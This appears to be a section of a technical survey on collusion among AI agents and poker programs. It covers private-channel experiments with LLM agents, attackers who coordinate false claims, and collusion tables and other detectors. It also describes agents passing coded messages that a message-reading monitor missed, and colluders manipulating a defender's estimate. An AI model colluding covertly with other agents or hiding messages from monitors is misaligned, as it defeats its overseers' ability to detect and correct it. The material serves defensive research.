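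In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude. They compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel, using 19 models and ten runs each. A language model also read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from the test without a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
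|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

About half the models would show a higher advantage by chance, so 11 of 19 is weak evidence. Without instructions to collude, the average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The average collusion rating rose by 0.51, and its interval of 0.35 to 0.71 excludes zero. The private channel therefore changed what agents said more clearly than what they did. A follow-up with 50 runs found a higher advantage for GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers had chosen that model because it showed a large effect in the first test.

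Even the higher rating may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take another so they don't duplicate work. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more opportunities to talk. They could do so by giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone can read.

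Some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Colluders running on Kimi-K2 gained little even when they chose their tasks first and better choices were available. Other colluders sometimes competed for the same ticket when they claimed authority or offered favours to influence outsiders, and their regret rose to as much as 2.8 times its usual level. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag some plans that never took effect, and one that tracks only actions would miss those plans.

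The researchers tested two defences:

| Attack | Defence | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair told to collude over tickets | A monitor reads the private channel and reports collusion to the group | Coalition advantage of 3.80 | 0.42 |
| Several agents spread a false claim about someone's availability | Everyone can see the true record | Accepted in 8 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 |

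### Separating coordination from numbers

To find out why a group of attackers succeeds, a tester can add one feature at a time:

| Attackers | What this adds to the previous test |
|---|---|
| None | The group's ordinary error rate |
| One | The effect of a single attacker |
| Several, each pushing a different wrong answer | The effect of more attackers |
| Several who push the same answer but don't know of each other | The effect of a shared target |
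| Several who know their allies and respond to them | The effect of coordinating in public |
| Several who can also talk privately | The effect of private communication |

Every test should use the same questions, models, roles and message limits. All attackers should get the same advice on how to persuade, so that joint attackers don't win just because they have better instructions. The tester should also rotate the attackers through the roles, since an attacker who makes the group's final decision doesn't need to persuade anyone.

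Nakamura and colleagues compared two attacks in meeting-scheduling experiments with GPT-4.1-mini. In one, all the attackers spread the same false claim about one agent. In the other, each attacker spread a false claim about a different agent. Sharing a target made the false claim more believable, but targeting different agents did more damage to the schedule.

In the same experiments, when attackers shared a target, belief in the false claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of attackers, but the schedule was damaged less than this would suggest. A tester who counted only the agents that believed the claim would therefore overstate the damage.

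### From success rates to worst-case losses

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as a loss of 0, an attack's success rate is the group's average loss under that attack. This corresponds to the loss term in the excess-loss formula, but only for the attackers the researchers tried.

A simple vote can give an upper limit on the formula's other term, the unavoidable loss. Suppose five agents vote without any discussion, and each of the three honest ones is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. All three are right 86% of the time, and they then outvote the two attackers, so the group loses at most 14%. If a debate among the same agents loses 46% to an attack, at least 32 percentage points of that loss are avoidable. A tester could run this vote on the same questions to measure the honest agents' accuracy instead of assuming 95%.

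Most of the attackers in these studies follow written instructions and were not trained to find the weaknesses of the particular group they attack. Luo and colleagues' adaptive attackers choose between only two responses to an ally. Hu and colleagues go further by revising each attack against a simulated reader, but an attack that fools that reader may not be the best one against the actual analyst. These success rates are therefore lower bounds on what better attackers could achieve against the same groups. The rates may not carry over to newer models, since none of the victims in the four attack studies is among the strongest models of late 2026.

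To get closer to the worst case, a tester could freeze the honest members and train the attackers together, as researchers do in simulated games. With language models, the tester could start with a method that takes less compute: have a program propose many joint strategies, keep those that do the most damage on one set of questions, and measure them on another. A pair may do more damage than a lone attacker with the same search budget simply because there are two of them, so the tester should also run a search for two attackers who share a target but can't tell which other member is their ally.

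## Strengthening the agent and detecting collusion

A tester who finds that a coalition can hurt an agent should first check how much of the loss is avoidable. In the three-penny game, an agent that tosses a fair coin has no excess loss, so retraining can't reduce its loss, and the owner has to change the rules or the players. An agent that always plays heads could halve its loss by tossing a fair coin instead.

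Some agents need both remedies. In the earlier game where a spy sees which of ten actions the agent picks, every agent loses 1 if the spy can talk. Stopping the spy from talking lowers the unavoidable loss to 0.1, but an agent that always picks the same action still loses 1 until its owner retrains it.

### The safest strategy and its price

Carminati and colleagues treat TMECor as a Nash equilibrium between the team and its opponent, so the solution includes a strategy for the agent as well as a plan for the attackers. An agent that follows this strategy never loses more on average than the unavoidable loss, whatever joint plan the team uses. Solvers for small games compute both sides together, so finding the agent's strategy takes no extra work. But the strategy protects only against the coalition and the communication in the model. An agent that is safe against players 2 and 3 may not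 be safe against players 2 and 4, or against partners who show each other their cards.

The safest strategy, flipping a fair coin, can lose more often than necessary when nobody colludes. Suppose the other two players in the three-penny game are honest, and each independently plays tails three-quarters of the time. An agent that always plays heads loses only when both of them play heads, which happens one time in 16. An agent that always plays tails loses nine times in 16, so an agent that flips a fair coin loses five times in 16, the average of the two.

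| Agent's strategy | Loss to honest players | Loss to a colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1/16 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 5/16 | 1/2 |

The fair coin saves 1/2 per round against colluders but costs 1/4 per round against honest players.

Poker programs face the same trade-off. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) used a three-player version of limit Texas hold'em with two betting rounds. In match results from *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012), a normal program lost about 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a colluding pair, while a program trained to defend against the pair lost about 23. But in a population of 14 programs, one that always played defensively won an average of only 20.1 thousandths per hand, compared with 32.1 for the normal program. The defensive program also lacks the TMECor guarantee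 because its training covered only one way of colluding.

### Playing safe only when collusion is likely

If the agent knows the probability $p$ that its opponents are colluding, it can choose the strategy with the lower expected loss. In the three-penny example, the two strategies lose the same amount when

$$\frac{1-p}{16}+p=\frac{5(1-p)}{16}+\frac p2,$$

which gives $p=1/3$. The agent should always play heads below that probability and toss a coin above it. In the poker experiments, constant defence cost about 13 per hand when no colluding pair was present and saved about 30 when the strong pair was. It would therefore pay off only if such a pair were present in roughly 30% of hands.

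Even perfect detection helps little if collusion is rare. Mazrooei and colleagues tested a program that always detected colluders at the table and defended only when they were present. It won 32.4, just 0.4 more than the normal program, because only two of the 78 pairs of opponents it could face were colluding.

An agent that is unsure of $p$ can mix the two strategies. If it uses the fair coin with probability $w$ and otherwise plays heads, it loses $1-w/2$ to colluders and $1/16+w/4$ to honest players. An owner who can tolerate a loss of 0.7 to colluders could set $w=0.6$, which reduces the loss to honest players to 0.21, from 0.31 when the agent always uses the fair coin. The agent should keep its random choices secret. For example, a toss between "always heads" and "always tails" limits the loss to 1/2 only if the attackers don't know the result.

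If the agent adjusts $w$ as it watches its opponents, colluders can manipulate the estimate. Suppose they play honestly for nine rounds at a stake of 1, then collude in a tenth round at a stake of 20. An agent that counts rounds estimates a 10% chance of collusion, always plays heads, and loses 20 in the last round. Flipping a fair coin would have lost 10 on average. The agent can protect itself by never letting $w$ fall below a fixed minimum, and by setting a higher minimum when the stakes are high. A rival might also fake signs of collusion to make the agent too cautious, so $w$ may need an upper limit.

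### Collusion tables

To detect collusion from records of play, Mazrooei and colleagues measure how much each player's actions help or hurt every other player. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy. At each point in a hand, estimate what each player would win if everyone followed that strategy from then on. Call player $j$'s estimate $V_j$.
2. After every action, record how much each player's estimate changed.
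3. Add up the changes that each player caused. The entry for player $k$'s effect on player $j$ is
$$C(j,k)=\sum_{a\ \text{by}\ k}\big[V_j(\text{after }a)-V_j(\text{before }a)\big].$$
4. Average the entries over many hands and compute a score for each pair of players.

The researchers give this example for a single hand, shown here with one misprint corrected:

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck | Final result |
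|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A and B both lost money, so their results alone don't suggest collusion. But they had bad cards, and the table separates the effects of luck from those of their actions. The "total impact" score adds the pair's effects on themselves and each other: $-3+13+8-6=12$. The "marginal impact" score measures how much better each treats the other than it treats C: $(8+5)+(13+7)=33$. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

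The researchers had no records of human games with known colluders, so they built colluding programs. Each program maximised its own winnings plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. In Mazrooei's tests, a pair won 4 per hand with $\lambda=0.3$ and 59 with $\lambda=0.9$. If $\lambda$ were exactly 1, the partners would act at random once the third player had folded, because their combined winnings would be the same whichever of them won.

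The population of 14 contained a strong and a weak version of each of seven types, including one colluding pair at each level. It also contained "accidental colluders", which always helped the player on one side of them, whoever it was. Every possible group of three played a million hands. The table shows where the two real colluding pairs ranked among all 91 pairs:

| Score | Reference strategy | Strong pair | Weak pair |
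|---|---|---|---|
| Total impact | Strong | 1st | 2nd |
| Total impact | Medium | 1st | 4th |
| Marginal impact | Strong | 2nd | 3rd |
| Marginal impact | Medium | 2nd | 3rd |

Accidental colluders filled the other places in the top four. With the strong reference strategy, the weak pair's total impact was 38.6 and the highest accidental pair's was 37.5, a difference well within the margin of error of about 15. The method can therefore find players who help each other, but it doesn't show whether they intend to. It still did better than a ranking by winnings, which put the weak pair 11th.

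Both pairs stayed in the top four when the researchers used only a tenth of the hands, but each pair had still played 1.2 million hands together. Mazrooei and colleagues cite a study of online professionals who often played over 400,000 hands a year. At that rate, a pair would need about three years at the same tables to produce that much data.

Detection also depends on the reference strategy. When Mazrooei used one that always called, four of the five scores tested failed to pick out the colluders at a three-player table. No score detected a pair of very weak colluders who could only tell good cards from bad ones, but that pair lost money anyway. None of the colluders knew about the detector or tried to avoid it.

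### Correlated actions and coded messages

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for players whose actions are related. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much one player's action reveals about another's:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

In the three-penny game, the measure is 0 when the attackers toss separate coins and 1 bit when they copy one shared toss. Bonjour and colleagues report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it to poker.

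The method misses collusion between attackers whose actions never vary. Two attackers who always play heads also score 0, yet they win every round against an agent that always plays heads. Honest poker players can score above 0 because they react to the same public cards, so a tester should compare actions taken in similar situations.

A tester can check language-model agents for collusion by replaying their records. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, simulated markets in which the first letter of one seller's message told a partner whether to keep or lower its price. The test rewords the message without changing its meaning, then compares how much this changes the actions of the partner and of a fresh copy of the same model, which gets the same public information but not the secret instructions. When there was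 a code, the partner's actions changed by 0.48–0.59 more than the copy's, on a scale where 1 means a complete change in behaviour. Without a code, the difference was close to zero.

A monitor that read only the speaker's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, and one that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten honest markets. The replay test can't detect codes that depend on a message's meaning, and it relies on the colluders not knowing about it. Owners who can access the models' internal activations can also search them for signs of collusion, as *Detecting collusion through multi-agent interpretability* describes.

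### Games that expose partners

A platform can also design games that lead colluding players to reveal themselves. In *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024), one player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give another player 2. A selfish player accepts this trade only if the two share their winnings, because the pair then gains 1 in total.

The platform can test many pairs at once. Suppose players 1 and 4 are partners, and so are players 2 and 3. In round one, each player can help anyone with a lower number, and players 3 and 4 accept. In round two, both can help only player 1. Player 4 accepts and player 3 refuses, so player 3's partner must be player 2. The platform can identify every coalition among $n$ players by repeatedly halving the list of possible partners this way, which takes at most $\log_2 n+2$ rounds, or eight rounds for 64 players. An earlier method, from *Learning Coalition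 Structures with Games* (2023), needs a number of rounds proportional to $n\log n$, because it reveals only whether anyone wants to deviate, not who.

A version for second-price auctions gives each bidder a personal reserve price. One bidder values the item at 1 and also has a reserve of 1, so it can't profit by buying. Another has no use for the item but has a reserve of 0, so it should bid only if it can pass the item to a partner. With 64 bidders and rings of at most two bidders, this takes up to 22 auctions.

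The method assumes that players maximise their coalition's payoff and don't try to fool the platform. A language model that is generous to strangers might give up 1 so that someone else gains 2, and so look like a colluder. Real colluders could refuse the trade to stay hidden, but they would lose the net gain of 1. Hiding can also reduce the harm that colluders do. The consultancy Oxera argued in *The effective use of cartel screens* (2013) that firms trying to avoid detection have to behave more competitively, which leaves them less freedom to set prices.

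### Why most flagged pairs may be innocent

A poker site with 1,000 players has 499,500 possible pairs. Suppose 50 of them collude, and a test catches 90% of colluding pairs while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest ones. If the site runs the test on every pair, then tests the flagged pairs again on new hands, it gets:

| | Colluding pairs | Honest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 50 | 499,450 |
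| Flagged once | 45 | About 4,995 |
| Flagged twice | About 41 | About 50 |

After one test, fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs are colluding. In the three-penny example, the agent should toss a coin only if the chance of collusion is above one-third, so a single flag wouldn't justify changing strategy, let alone a ban. After two tests, the chance is about 45%, which is enough to justify tossing the coin but not accusing anyone.

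The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Accidental colluders would probably fail both, because their style of play doesn't change. Before it punishes anyone, the site therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as payments between the players or a shared device.

### Changing the rules

Rotating the seats prevents colluders from keeping the best ones. Mazrooei's results with $\lambda=0.9$ show how much the seats matter in three-player poker, where player 3 acts last:

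| Pair's seats | Winnings without collusion | Winnings with collusion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −276 | −260 | 17 |
| 2 and 3 | 95 | 153 | 58 |
| 1 and 3 | 182 | 283 | 101 |

A pair that always sat in seats 1 and 3 would gain 101 per hand from collusion. Rotating seats reduces the average gain to 59.

Random assignment to tables can do much more by keeping partners apart. If a site randomly assigns 1,000 players to tables of six, a player has only a 0.5% chance of sitting with a particular partner. But if one person operates 100 of the accounts, each of those accounts would share a table with at least one of the others 41% of the time. Identity checks that cut the number of accounts to ten would reduce this to about 4%. But they wouldn't stop separate people from colluding, or one person from borrowing other people's identities.

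Assigning players to tables at random also makes detection harder. A player who plays 400,000 hands a year would share only about 2,000 of them with any one partner, far too few to build a collusion table. A site that separates players successfully may not need to detect pairs, but it should still look for larger groups by combining the evidence from all their members.

Limits on repeated meetings work best against rivals who collude because they fear retaliation. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price, and sellers who know they won't meet again have a similar reason to ignore the future. The limits don't help against programs that share a single owner, because those programs cooperate without any threat of punishment.

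An organiser can also change the game. Guts poker, for example, has the Weenie rule to protect a lone player from two colluders. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that three kinds of changes to a game reduced collusion between learning agents. After any such change, the tester should recompute the unavoidable loss and retrain both the agent and the attackers, because their old strategies may not work under the new rules.
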